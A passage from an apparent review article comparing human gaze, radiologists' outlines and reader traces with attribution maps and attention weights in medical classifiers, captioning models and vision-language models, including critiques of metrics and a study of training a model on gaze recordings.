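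Outlines are easier than gaze to match with a particular model output. Radiologists draw one outline per finding and Grad-CAM produces one map per finding, so researchers don't have to merge 14 maps or guess which fixations belonged to which abnormality. But a normal X-ray has no outline, so researchers can't use outlines to test what a network relies on when it classifies an image as normal. Outlines also depend on what the radiologists noticed, so if they all overlook a nodule, a model map that marks it counts as wrong.

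### A nodule and a heart border

Imagine an X-ray divided into ten equal regions, with a small, obvious nodule filling one of them. A radiologist looks at it for 25 seconds, spending 8 on the heart border to decide whether the heart is enlarged, 1 on the nodule and 2 on each of the other eight regions. The radiologist decides that the heart is normal and outlines the nodule. One model map marks only the nodule, and another marks only the heart border. For the shuffled score, suppose that radiologists usually spend 8 seconds on the heart border and divide the rest evenly among the other regions.

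| Measure | Map of the nodule | Map of the heart border |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the outline | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with gaze (NCC) | −0.27 | 0.99 |
| Shuffled NCC | −0.16 | −0.01 |

If the network reported a nodule, comparing the maps with the outline ranks them sensibly. Comparing them with gaze wrongly ranks the heart border map higher, because the radiologist took longer to judge the heart border. Correcting for the usual viewing pattern removes that map's high score, but it doesn't raise the nodule map's score, because the radiologist spent less time than usual looking at the nodule region.

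If the network's output is that the heart is not enlarged, the evidence is at the heart border. A map that highlights the border gets no credit when scored against radiologists' outlines, because radiologists don't outline a normal heart.

### Two measures of localization

Localization means finding where an abnormality is, and researchers usually measure it in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the area $A$ that a map marks with the area $B$ inside the radiologist's outline:

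$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Intersection over union is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A map that covers the whole abnormality plus twice that area of healthy tissue scores 0.33. Because a heat map has no edge, researchers first have to choose a brightness above which a pixel counts as marked.

The hit rate, which needs no such cut-off, is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map falls inside the outline. A map can score a hit while getting the size and shape of the abnormality completely wrong.

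### Grad-CAM against a second group of radiologists

Saporta and colleagues used both measures to test seven attribution methods on ten findings. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The methods were Grad-CAM, two of its relatives, one that covers patches of the image one at a time, and three that trace an output back to individual pixels.

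The researchers trained convolutional networks of three designs on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, using labels for whole images, without outlines. Two radiologists outlined the findings on a separate test set of 668 X-rays, and the researchers treated these outlines as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. The researchers used these three radiologists' scores against the first group's outlines as the human benchmark.

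Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally located the findings best, so the researchers used this combination for the main comparison. They averaged the maps from an ensemble of trained networks, which improved localization. The table compares Grad-CAM with the radiologists and gives the differences as percentages of the radiologists' scores.

| Result for Grad-CAM | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
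| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 18.2% to 29.6% | 23.1% to 35.5% |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Largest gap (lung lesions) | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |

The comparison helped both the radiologists and the network. The radiologists knew which findings were present and only had to locate them. The researchers left out cases in which the network had marked no area, so findings it had failed to detect did not lower its score.

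Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, but these results show a weakness of IoU. On consolidation, its IoU was 128% higher, but its hit rate was not significantly better. Consolidation often has no clear edge, so two radiologists can agree on where it is and still draw very different outlines. If one draws a small outline inside the other's large one, their IoU is low, and a broad model map may overlap the large outline better. Even for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists' outlines matched best, their average IoU was only 0.72.

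### Small and complicated shapes

Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Saporta and colleagues estimated that IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding, and fell by 0.425 from the least to the most elongated. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists also depended on size and shape, so the general difficulty of outlining these findings doesn't fully explain the results.

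The researchers suggest that the coarse Grad-CAM grid is part of the reason. If a 14 × 14 grid covers an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels across. A round nodule 60 pixels across, or roughly 1.2 centimetres on an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, fills only 14% of a cell, so even a map that marked exactly the right cell would have an IoU of 0.14. The brightest point could also miss the nodule, since the map can't show where in the cell the nodule lies.

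The network detected support devices, such as tubes, wires and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but its maps located them poorly. The maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, compared with a hit rate above 0.9 for the radiologists. A coarse grid can't trace a thin tube closely, but the network may also have recognised these X-rays partly from something other than the device. The scores don't separate errors in what the network used from errors in the method that made the map.

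### When the network is more confident

For all ten findings, IoU was higher when the network gave the finding a higher probability. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.285 across all findings combined. Saporta and colleagues suggest that attribution maps may therefore be safer to use when a network makes a positive prediction with high confidence.

The relationship between confidence and IoU comes partly from how the researchers calculated IoU. They blanked the map whenever the network's probability fell below a chosen level, so a real abnormality that received a low probability had an IoU of zero. Hit rates did not have this problem, because the researchers took the brightest point from every map, however low the probability. When they used hits, higher confidence was associated with better localization for only four of the ten findings. A correlation of 0.285 is also too weak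 for a clinician to judge from the network's confidence whether a particular map is right.

### A score that counts the shared background

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle report much higher agreement with radiologists in *Is our attention misplaced?* (*Journal of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, January 2026). They compared a vision transformer with ResNet50, a convolutional network, on chest X-rays that radiologists had annotated with boxes. Both networks classified the X-rays as healthy or abnormal.

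| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with radiologists' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 77.4% | 94.72% |
| ResNet50 | 70.4% | 88.07% |

They found the same order on a set of mammograms (96.96% against 94.85%) and concluded that the attention of vision transformers is "not misplaced".

Their agreement score is the share of pixels on which the map and the radiologist's annotation match, including all those that neither marks:

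$$\text{Agreement}=\frac{|A\cap B|+|\text{pixels in neither } A \text{ nor } B|}{|\text{all pixels}|}$$

If a radiologist's box covers 5% of an X-ray and a model map marks a non-overlapping 5%, their IoU is zero, but their agreement is 90% because both leave the other 90% of the image unmarked.

A blank map can score even higher. The published accuracy figures imply that about two thirds of the test X-rays were healthy, and a blank map agrees perfectly with an X-ray that has no boxes. If the boxes covered an average of 15% of each abnormal X-ray, a blank map would score 95% overall, slightly more than the vision transformer. Zhu and colleagues do not report a blank map's score, so the transformer's 94.72% is not evidence that it located disease.

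The difference between the two networks is also hard to interpret. It may exist only because the transformer's maps marked less of the image. The researchers also made the maps in different ways, combining attention weights across layers for the transformer and covering patches of the image for ResNet50. The transformer was first trained to fill in missing parts of chest X-rays, while most of ResNet50 was trained only on everyday photographs. Any of these differences could have changed the scores, so the study doesn't show that transformers in general agree better with radiologists.

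### Traces from 501 readers

Outlines from two or three radiologists show little about how much experts vary. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 103,592 readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The readers explained their reasoning aloud while dragging a cursor over the areas they were considering. Some X-rays had as many as 36 readers, but the average was about two.

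These cursor traces differ from both gaze and outlines. They are deliberate, like outlines, and leave out quick glances the reader didn't think worth marking. But they also cover areas that the reader considered and judged healthy. Even in the third of readings with the narrowest coverage, the trace passed through an average of 6.4 of the 16 zones into which the researchers divided the chest.

Two readers' traces of the same X-ray had an average IoU of 0.60. The median was 0.62 for "No Finding", where there was no disease to locate, and between 0.60 and 0.64 for most abnormalities. Much of the overlap must therefore come from readers covering the same parts of the chest, so the average doesn't show that they agreed about where the disease was.

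Agreement about which findings were present varied much more. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, 0.90 for fluid around the lungs and 0.89 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.60 for lung lesions and 0.30 for pneumonia. Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vaguely defined labels rather than to how rare the findings were. Fractures were rare but had a kappa of 0.70, probably because a broken bone looks distinctive.

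Some of these values are far above those from REFLACX. For pulmonary oedema, kappa was 0.71 in CheXthought and 0.10 in REFLACX. One possible reason is that the CheXthought readers could open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes. The readers mentioned only 55% of the pneumothoraces listed in the reports, so they were not simply copying them. But two readers who have seen the same report are not independent, so kappa may overstate how well they would agree without it.

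### Disagreement between people and models

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often people and three VLMs (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) disagreed about whether a finding was present. The table gives the overall rates and the findings with the most instructive differences.

| Finding | Between people | Between models and people | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
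| No Finding | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Atelectasis | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |

The overall rates are nearly equal, but this may not mean that a model differs from a radiologist no more than another radiologist does. The rate between people comes from 300 CheXthought images, and the other two come from 604 images from different collections. If one set was harder, the rates aren't comparable. The rate between people is also hard to reconcile with the kappa values, because pneumothorax had the highest kappa of any finding and also the highest disagreement rate of the nine in the study's full table.

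Comparing the last two columns is safer, because they use the same images. The models disagreed with one another in 24.4% of cases about whether an X-ray was normal, but with people in 44.1%. Agreement among several models is therefore a poor check on whether they are right. For atelectasis, however, the models disagreed with one another more than with people. All these rates measure disagreement about the answers, so two readers who agree could still have used different parts of the image.

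Sharma and colleagues compared the locations highlighted in Grad-CAM maps with the readers' traces on 300 X-rays. The maps came from two versions of an open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers had trained both versions on the readers' spoken reasoning, and one on the trace coordinates as well. They measured agreement with a "residual correlation", presumably calculated after removing some shared pattern. It averaged 0.083 for the version trained on reasoning alone and −0.004 for the version also trained on coordinates. On 600 X-rays from other collections, the version trained on coordinates classified findings more accurately (62.7% against 52.3%). The coordinates seem to have improved its answers without making its Grad-CAM maps more like the readers' traces.

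## Vision-language models compared with viewers given the same task

A vision-language model can receive almost the same instructions as a person, such as to describe a picture or to look for a bottle in it. People look at different places when their task changes, so researchers can test whether a model's map changes in the same way. They take the map from the model's attention weights or ask the model to name places in the picture. In a study that used both methods on the same models, the named places matched gaze better than the attention weights did. But a model may name places where people tend to look without relying on those places itself.

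### Four captioning models and 49 viewers

For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian and colleagues recorded the gaze of 49 students on 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. In the description task, 22 students described the whole scene. In the social task, the other 27 chose one person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The researchers then trained four captioning models on the same two tasks.

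A captioning model has an encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a decoder, which writes the caption and computes attention weights over the grid. The four models combined two encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with two decoders, an LSTM and a Transformer. The LSTM keeps a running summary of the caption and computes one set of attention weights for each word, as in the 2015 model by Xu and colleagues. The Transformer has 32 heads, each with its own set of attention weights. All four models were trained on the same captions with the same settings, so differences between their maps should come mainly from their design.

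The LSTM models reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, and the Transformer models reached 47% to 74%. The choice of decoder accounted for 43% of the variation in agreement, compared with 9% for the choice of encoder.

The researchers also calculated effect sizes across pictures, dividing the average difference between two models by the standard deviation of that difference. Using an LSTM instead of a Transformer gave effect sizes of 0.70 to 1.18, and using a CNN instead of a ViT gave 0.29 to 0.64. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.18 means the LSTM model matched gaze better than the Transformer model on about 88% of the pictures, and 0.29 means the CNN model matched gaze better than the ViT model on about 61%.

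The Transformer decoders also had more layers and parameters than the LSTM, so the LSTM may be more human-like because it is smaller rather than because of how it computes attention. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of decoder type from that of size.

Each Transformer score comes from the single attention head that best matched human gaze. This selection raised the Transformers' scores, so it can't explain why the LSTM models scored higher.

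### The best-matching maps were almost flat

To measure how widely a map spreads its attention, Christian and colleagues calculated its entropy, rescaled so that 1 means perfectly even attention and 0 means a single point. With $\alpha_i$ for the share of attention on grid cell $i$,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\alpha_i\log\alpha_i,\qquad n=196^{H}$$

The second formula converts the entropy into an equivalent number of cells, $n$. A map with attention spread equally over 20 cells and none elsewhere has $n=20$. The table also gives the Spearman correlation between the maps for the two tasks, averaged over the pictures.

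| Source of the map | Equivalent number of cells (of 196) | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 to 26 | 0.66 |
| CNN with LSTM | about 195 | 0.75 |
| ViT with LSTM | about 195 | 0.77 |
| CNN with Transformer | 91 to 118 | 0.34 |
| ViT with Transformer | 121 to 148 | 0.35 |

The LSTM models ranked parts of the image in a fairly human-like order but gave them all nearly the same weight. Rank correlation is unaffected by this flatness. However, the LSTM models also beat the Transformers on five other scores, including histogram intersection, which measures how much two attention maps overlap and penalises maps that are too flat.

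Christian and colleagues suggest that flat maps may have an advantage because people explore a new picture before they know what to say about it. A map that covers most of the picture can account for some of that exploration, even though the model processes all 196 cells at once instead of exploring them.

The LSTM maps changed less between tasks than people's gaze did, and the Transformer maps changed more. This comparison is rough, partly because the human figure comes from comparing two different groups of students. The models also differed between tasks, because the researchers made the social versions by training the description models further on captions from another 17 people. The change in a model's map therefore reflects extra training as well as a new task. Even a map that changed a lot may not have changed in the same way as people's gaze.

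### Agreement beyond the centre

Christian and colleagues compared the four models with simple baselines and with two large VLMs, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, which they did not train on these tasks. The next table gives each map's agreement with gaze as a percentage of the human ceiling. The corrected columns use partial correlation to remove the average viewing pattern from both the maps and the ceiling.

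| Map | Social | Social, corrected | Description | Description, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| CNN with Transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| ViT with Transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other pictures | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
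| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Strength of edges | 67% | 53% | 80% | 66% |

The maps from all four trained models still agreed somewhat with human gaze after the correction, so they contain information about the particular picture. The LSTM models also still agreed with gaze more than the Transformers with the same encoder did, although the difference was no longer significant for the CNN encoder in the description task.

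The CNN encoder's apparent advantage is less certain, because some of it came from favouring the middle of the picture. In the description task, the CNN with an LSTM led the ViT with an LSTM by six percentage points before the correction and trailed it by nine afterwards. The CNN's maps also correlated more strongly with the average gaze (0.55 compared with 0.41).

In the social task, an outline of every person in the picture matched gaze better than any of the models did. This is unsurprising, because the students had to choose a person. A model could therefore score very well on this task just by detecting people, without working out what they are paying attention to.

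In the description task, even a map of edges scored higher than all four trained models after the correction. The comparison slightly favours the edge map, because the researchers blurred it by the amount that suited it best and left the trained models' maps unblurred. Still, these scores are weak evidence that the trained models' maps capture much about the meaning of a scene that a simple image filter misses.

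Christian and colleagues describe their best model, the CNN with an LSTM, as comparable to the two large VLMs. Their table supports this only for Molmo's uncorrected scores. Qwen3.5 matched gaze significantly less well than the CNN-LSTM did. Once the centre was removed, Molmo scored well above the CNN-LSTM, at 89% against 54% in the description task.

Molmo's score also comes from one head, selected from 784, but luck in the selection added almost nothing to it. Qwen3.5 had only 128 candidate heads, and its map had 8 × 8 cells, compared with 28 × 28 for Molmo. Either difference could have contributed to Qwen3.5's lower score.

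The ranking changed again when Christian and colleagues used the maps to predict brain activity in scans of eight people who had each seen about 1,000 pictures. The choice of encoder affected the predictions, but the choice of decoder made no overall difference. With the CNN encoder, however, the Transformer's maps predicted brain activity better than the LSTM's, the reverse of the result for gaze. The people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre and judged whether they had seen each picture before, instead of captioning it.

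### Asking a model where it would look

A VLM that writes text doesn't produce a gaze pattern, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes deriving one as a research question in itself. To avoid this problem, the study used CLIP, a simpler model that scores how well a text fits an image. Attribution maps of CLIP's scores predicted which objects people prefer to look at while they listen to a sentence.

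Researchers can also ask a model where it would look. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes to two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. In the search condition, the prompt named an object such as a bottle or a clock. The model had to point to the object if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to every place it would examine before deciding. In the free-viewing condition, the model had to point to the places it would naturally look at while studying the picture for a memory test.

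Zhang adapted these prompts from the instructions in two existing gaze datasets, in which one group of ten people searched the scenes and another group of ten studied them for a memory test. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. Zhang kept the first five points of every answer, blurred them into a map and calculated its Pearson correlation with the map of people's fixations.

The next table gives the average correlations. The last two columns, for maps made from attention weights, come from a separate test described below.

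| Model and instruction | Named places, search gaze | Named places, free-viewing gaze | Weights, search gaze | Weights, free-viewing gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target present* | | | | |
| Qwen, search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, search | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, free viewing | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| *Target absent* | | | | |
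| Qwen, search | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, search | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, free viewing | 0.27 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

When Qwen searched for an object that was present, the places it named correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching and at only 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing freely. Its free-viewing answers correlated at 0.48 with free-viewing gaze and at 0.35 with search gaze. Gemma's answers for each task also correlated more strongly with the gaze of people doing that task. Everyone saw the same pictures, so a model that marked the same eye-catching places under both instructions could not have produced this pattern.

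Zhang also tested whether each model's map changed in the same places as people's gaze. For every scene, the study subtracted the free-viewing map from the search map, for the model ($M$) and for people ($H$), and correlated the two differences:

$$F=r\big(M_{\text{search}}-M_{\text{free}},\;H_{\text{search}}-H_{\text{free}}\big)$$

Anything a map shows equally under both instructions cancels out. With the target present, $F$ averaged 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma and was positive for about 99% of scenes. This is better evidence of a human-like response to the task than the captioning models gave, because each model received both instructions without being changed, and its map shifted in the same direction as human gaze.

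Neither model was trained specifically to predict these fixations, yet Qwen scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.68 of a model trained on gaze from the same dataset. The gaze-trained model scored higher when the target was absent (0.54 against 0.45) and in free viewing (0.59 against 0.48). Zhang gives no human ceiling, so it isn't clear how much the models could still improve.

### Searching for something that isn't there

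High agreement on scenes with a target may only show that people and the model both found the object. People needed just two or three fixations on average in these scenes, and the prompt instructed the model to point to the target if it was visible. An object detector that doesn't model human search would also show high agreement with people.

Scenes without the target are a stricter test because there is nothing to detect. To match people, the model has to identify places where the object could plausibly be. The dataset's creators also chose scenes where the object would fit, such as a kitchen without a sink, so that viewers couldn't rule it out at a glance.

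Agreement with search gaze fell to 0.45 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, but the crossover remained. The correlation between the two difference maps averaged 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma, and was positive for 92% and 87% of the scenes. The models' maps therefore partly predict where people look for missing objects. The models' developers don't fully disclose the training data, which may include some of the photographs. Zhang points out that familiarity with a photograph wouldn't explain why the two instructions led to different maps that each matched the corresponding gaze.

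Centre bias may explain part of the free-viewing result. People favoured the middle of the picture under both instructions, slightly more in free viewing than in search. The models' points were biased towards the middle only in free viewing. Those points could therefore match free-viewing gaze slightly better than search gaze just by being central. Centre bias can't explain why the models' search points agreed with the gaze of people who were searching.

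The human maps also contain different numbers of fixations, about 125 per scene for free viewing and 34 for search, because people stopped searching as soon as they had an answer. A map built from fewer fixations is patchier and harder to match, but the search answers still matched search gaze better.

### What the same models' attention weights showed

Zhang made a second set of maps from the attention weights of Qwen and Gemma as they processed the prompt. For search, these maps show the attention from the word naming the target to each part of the picture, minus the attention from the rest of the prompt. For free viewing, they use the word "remember" instead of the target's name.

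The attention weights matched human gaze less well than the named places did under every instruction. The drop was greatest for Gemma's free-viewing maps, from 0.43 to 0.13 with the target present. Each map still matched the corresponding kind of human gaze better than the other kind, and Zhang takes this as a sign that the models represent the goal internally.

The way Zhang selected the layers weakens that conclusion. Zhang used 54 pilot pictures to choose the layers whose search maps best matched people's search fixations, then chose a single, different layer for free viewing because no wider group of layers matched free-viewing gaze. A layer that marks prominent objects whatever the prompt would do well in the free-viewing selection. Some of the crossover in the weights could therefore come from comparing different layers rather than from a response to the instruction. Zhang tested on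 separate pictures, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Qwen's results for absent targets support the same conclusion. Its weights for the free-viewing instruction correlated better with people's search gaze (0.29) than its weights for the search instruction did (0.21). The named places didn't have this problem.

The attention weights are also taken while the model processes the prompt, before it writes any answer. Qwen then writes a long chain of reasoning, during which it can draw on the picture many more times. A gap between the early weights and the places it finally names is therefore expected, and neither map records everything that happens in between.

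### The order of looking

Zhang also tested whether the models gave locations in the order in which people fixated them. The study compared each model's first five points with people's first five fixations in scenes without the target, then subtracted the score that the same points received in random order. The difference was near zero for both models in search, but order agreement was stronger in free viewing.

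The prompts may explain some of this difference, because both called for a ranking by likelihood rather than the order in which people look. In free viewing, places were to be ranked by how likely they were to draw attention, which should correspond fairly well to what people look at first. In a search, the most likely place for the target may be far from the middle of the picture, and a person starting from the middle may check something closer on the way.

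Qwen's written reasoning suggests another explanation, that the model named likely locations to meet the request after it had already concluded that the target was absent. When searching for a bottle in a picture of a buffet table, Qwen wrote early on that no bottle was visible, then listed places where one might be, such as behind a stack of plates. Zhang found that Qwen's responses often followed this order. A person has to look at the likely places before concluding that the target is absent.

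The study found that Qwen's written reasoning was closer in meaning to the target's name during search, and to words such as "striking" and "prominent" during free viewing. Some of the free-viewing language may follow the wording of the prompt, which asked what would draw the model's attention. Written reasoning also doesn't necessarily describe the computation that produced an answer, as Zhang acknowledges.

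### Everyday scenes with hazards

Wang and Vallejo asked their four commercial models directly to predict human gaze. Their 33 pictures showed streets, corridors, public spaces and green areas, some with possible dangers such as vehicles or obstacles. The researchers told the ten viewers that they would later choose the pictures they liked most and least, so that the viewers wouldn't deliberately look for risks. The prompt for the models instead told each one to act as an expert and predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing.

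The average Pearson correlation with gaze was 0.57 for Gemini Pro, 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for Gemini Flash and 0.43 for Claude. GPT-4o's correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the pictures. Agreement was strongest where something risky was in one well-defined place. Wang and Vallejo think the weakest cases were mostly scenes in which people's gaze was spread out.

Wang and Vallejo call GPT-4o's output "risk heatmaps" and connect the agreement to negativity bias, people's tendency to notice threats. Their evidence doesn't support that connection. They prompted the models to give high weight to hazards, along with faces, people, vehicles, animals and readable text. A model that followed this list would mark hazards even if it hadn't learned that people notice them. The researchers also didn't label the risky parts of the pictures, so they can't say whether viewers looked at hazards more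 than at, for example, faces. For a better test, they suggest that future work compare neutral and risky versions of the same scene.

The gaze maps could also contain errors from head movement. Wang and Vallejo used eye-tracking glasses, which record gaze relative to the wearer's field of view rather than the screen. For each ten-second viewing, they marked the corners of the screen by hand in a single video frame and applied that position to the whole viewing. If the viewer's head moved during that time, part of their gaze would end up in the wrong place on the picture.

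### Predicting where people look and relying on the same places

A model's predictions of where people will look can match human gaze even if the model doesn't use those parts of the picture in any other task. Suppose a photograph of a street shows a large face in the middle and a small "no entry" sign at the edge. A model asked where people will look can correctly name the face, but it needs the sign to say whether a car may turn into the street. The first answer draws on what the model has learned about people. Zhang asks the models where they themselves "would" look, but they don't move their gaze around a picture, so their answers could draw on the same learned information about people.

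In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, people and VLMs answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded pictures. The models also pointed to the evidence for each step. Before any extra training, the points from Qwen3-VL-8B predicted people's fixations only 0.46 bits better than a uniform map, compared with 1.97 bits for the human reference, which splits a single viewing in two. About half of the model's points lay near a fixation, but only 27% of fixations lay near one of its points.

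These figures are much weaker than Qwen's 0.73 in Zhang's study, although the tasks, metrics and model sizes differ. They also come closer to measuring the evidence the model uses, because the points are part of its reasoning. But the researchers caution that their score does not capture the model's internal attention, and a model can output points in one region while basing its answer on another.

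Researchers can find out what a model relies on by changing the picture and seeing whether the output changes. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026) does this with scene descriptions. Software removes one object from a photograph and fills in the gap. A VLM describes both the original and the edited picture, and a language program measures how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. The less similar they are, the more the model's description depended on that object. Repeating this for every object produces a map of how much each one affected the description, without asking the model where anyone would look.

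They first compared these maps with human descriptions of the same edited pictures. On 307 photographs, the object that mattered most to GPT-5.4's description also mattered most to people's descriptions 63% of the time. Two groups of five people agreed on the most important object 73% of the time. DeepGaze IIE, a fixation predictor trained on gaze, most strongly marked the object that mattered most to people's descriptions 46% of the time.

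The objects that were important in the models' descriptions also attracted people's gaze. In 40 pictures that 6,720 people had viewed freely, viewers spent about as long looking at the objects identified from GPT-5.4's descriptions as at those identified by DeepGaze IIE, with no significant difference. The result was similar for 36 pictures that 45 people had viewed in order to describe them, the same task the models had.

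Those 36 pictures form 18 pairs that look alike but mean different things. People's gaze maps differed considerably within a pair, with a median correlation of 0.25. DeepGaze IIE's maps hardly differed (0.95), and the maps based on the models' descriptions fell in between (0.50 and 0.55 for the two versions of the method). A fixation predictor can thus identify objects that people look at for a long time without capturing how a scene's meaning changes where they look.

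Wen and colleagues explain that removing objects has its own problems. If a photograph shows a birthday party, for example, editing out the cake may leave the description unchanged because the candles and hats still make the occasion clear. The cake then seems not to matter, although it is part of the evidence. Removing a table can leave its plates floating, and a description that mentions this makes the table seem more important than it was. A model may also infer the missing object from its surroundings and describe it anyway.

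The method works on whole objects and on descriptions, so it doesn't show which part of an object the model used or what it would rely on for a different question. But it does measure how the model's output depends on the picture, which cannot be determined by checking whether the places a model names match where people look.

People and models can also find the same pictures difficult while approaching the task differently. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people and three small Google models decide whether a picture contained a plain yellow square or cube among up to 256 items. The study did not record gaze. Across 18 kinds of picture, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. Both did well when the target had a unique colour and worse when they had to combine several features.

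The similarity did not hold when the researchers analysed pictures with and without the target separately. People usually took longer to decide that the target was absent, but they were more accurate when it was absent. The models tended to favour one answer. When the other items were yellow squares or cubes with a textured surface, the models missed about half of the targets in the largest displays but almost never reported one that wasn't there. In another condition, they tended to answer "present". The researchers tested these models in August 2025 without step-by-step reasoning, so the error rates are a poor guide to newer models. The difference in how people and models handled absent targets is still a reason not to infer a shared search process from a shared pattern of difficulty.

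*Matched Outcomes, Divergent Gaze* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) compares human viewers with foveated VLMs, which receive sharp detail only around a chosen point. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* cites it as evidence that similar performance can come from different strategies. A foveated model has to choose where to look next, as a person does, so the difference between its search and a human's can't be due to seeing the whole picture in full detail at once.

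## What happens when models are trained on human gaze

Existing models differ in design, size and training data, so comparing them can't show whether relying on the places people look at makes a model better. Researchers can test this with gaze supervision, which uses recorded gaze as a training signal. They increase a model's agreement with people about where to look, then check whether its answers improve.

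Models trained on gaze are usually also trained on other data, such as radiologists' dictated words or written reasoning. A fair test compares such a model with a second one trained the same way but without the gaze. Researchers can also train a model on real gaze recordings paired with the wrong images. If it does as well as the model trained on correctly paired recordings, the improvement didn't come from where people looked.

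AiR-M for VQA and the neural harmonizer for image classifiers, both described above, raised accuracy for some models by training on labelled regions or click maps. MULAN, a VQA model that Sood and colleagues published in 2023, used predicted human attention. One model predicted where people look in pictures, another predicted which words they dwell on, and MULAN built both predictions into the attention layers of a Transformer. More recent work uses recorded gaze.

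### Six ways to use the same recordings

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* compares six ways of training one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers recorded 58 people in 7,109 trials: 2,312 questions about charts, 2,652 counting tasks and 2,145 visual searches. People could zoom in and place markers on objects they had already counted. The researchers used 6,411 trials for training and held back the rest.

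A list of fixations doesn't include what the person was thinking at each one, so the researchers had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, write a line of reasoning with image coordinates attached to the steps. They gave it the image, the question and the fixations, but not the correct answer. It wrote 25 versions for each trial, and a checking step removed those with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition. The smaller model then learned to produce this kind of reasoning from the image and question alone.

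The six conditions differed in how they used the fixations:

- *No gaze*: the larger model received no fixations.
- *Every fixation*: it had to write a reasoning step for each fixation.
- *Shuffled*: it had to do the same with fixations from other trials.
- *Selected fixations*: it could leave fixations out but could not add other points.
- *Loose guide*: it could ignore fixations and add points of its own. The researchers call the resulting model GGR, for Gaze-Guided Reasoner.
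- *Raw gaze*: the training text combined the fixation coordinates with what the person had said aloud, without any reasoning from the larger model.

After this first stage, the researchers trained most of the models with reinforcement learning, without gaze data. The models tried out answers and earned rewards, mostly for correct ones. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks and agreement with human fixations, in bits per fixation above a uniform map.

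| Training | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Agreement after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Loose guide (GGR) | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
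| Raw gaze | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

Training the model to explain every fixation produced the highest agreement with human gaze after the first stage, but accuracy hardly changed from the original model's. Training on raw gaze also raised agreement but made the answers worse. People return to places they have already seen, sometimes because they have forgotten what was there, and check objects they then reject. The model trained to explain every fixation learned to go back in the same way. Even after reinforcement learning, re-examination was 54.8 percentage points more common in its reasoning than in the original model's, and it often led to confusion and loops.

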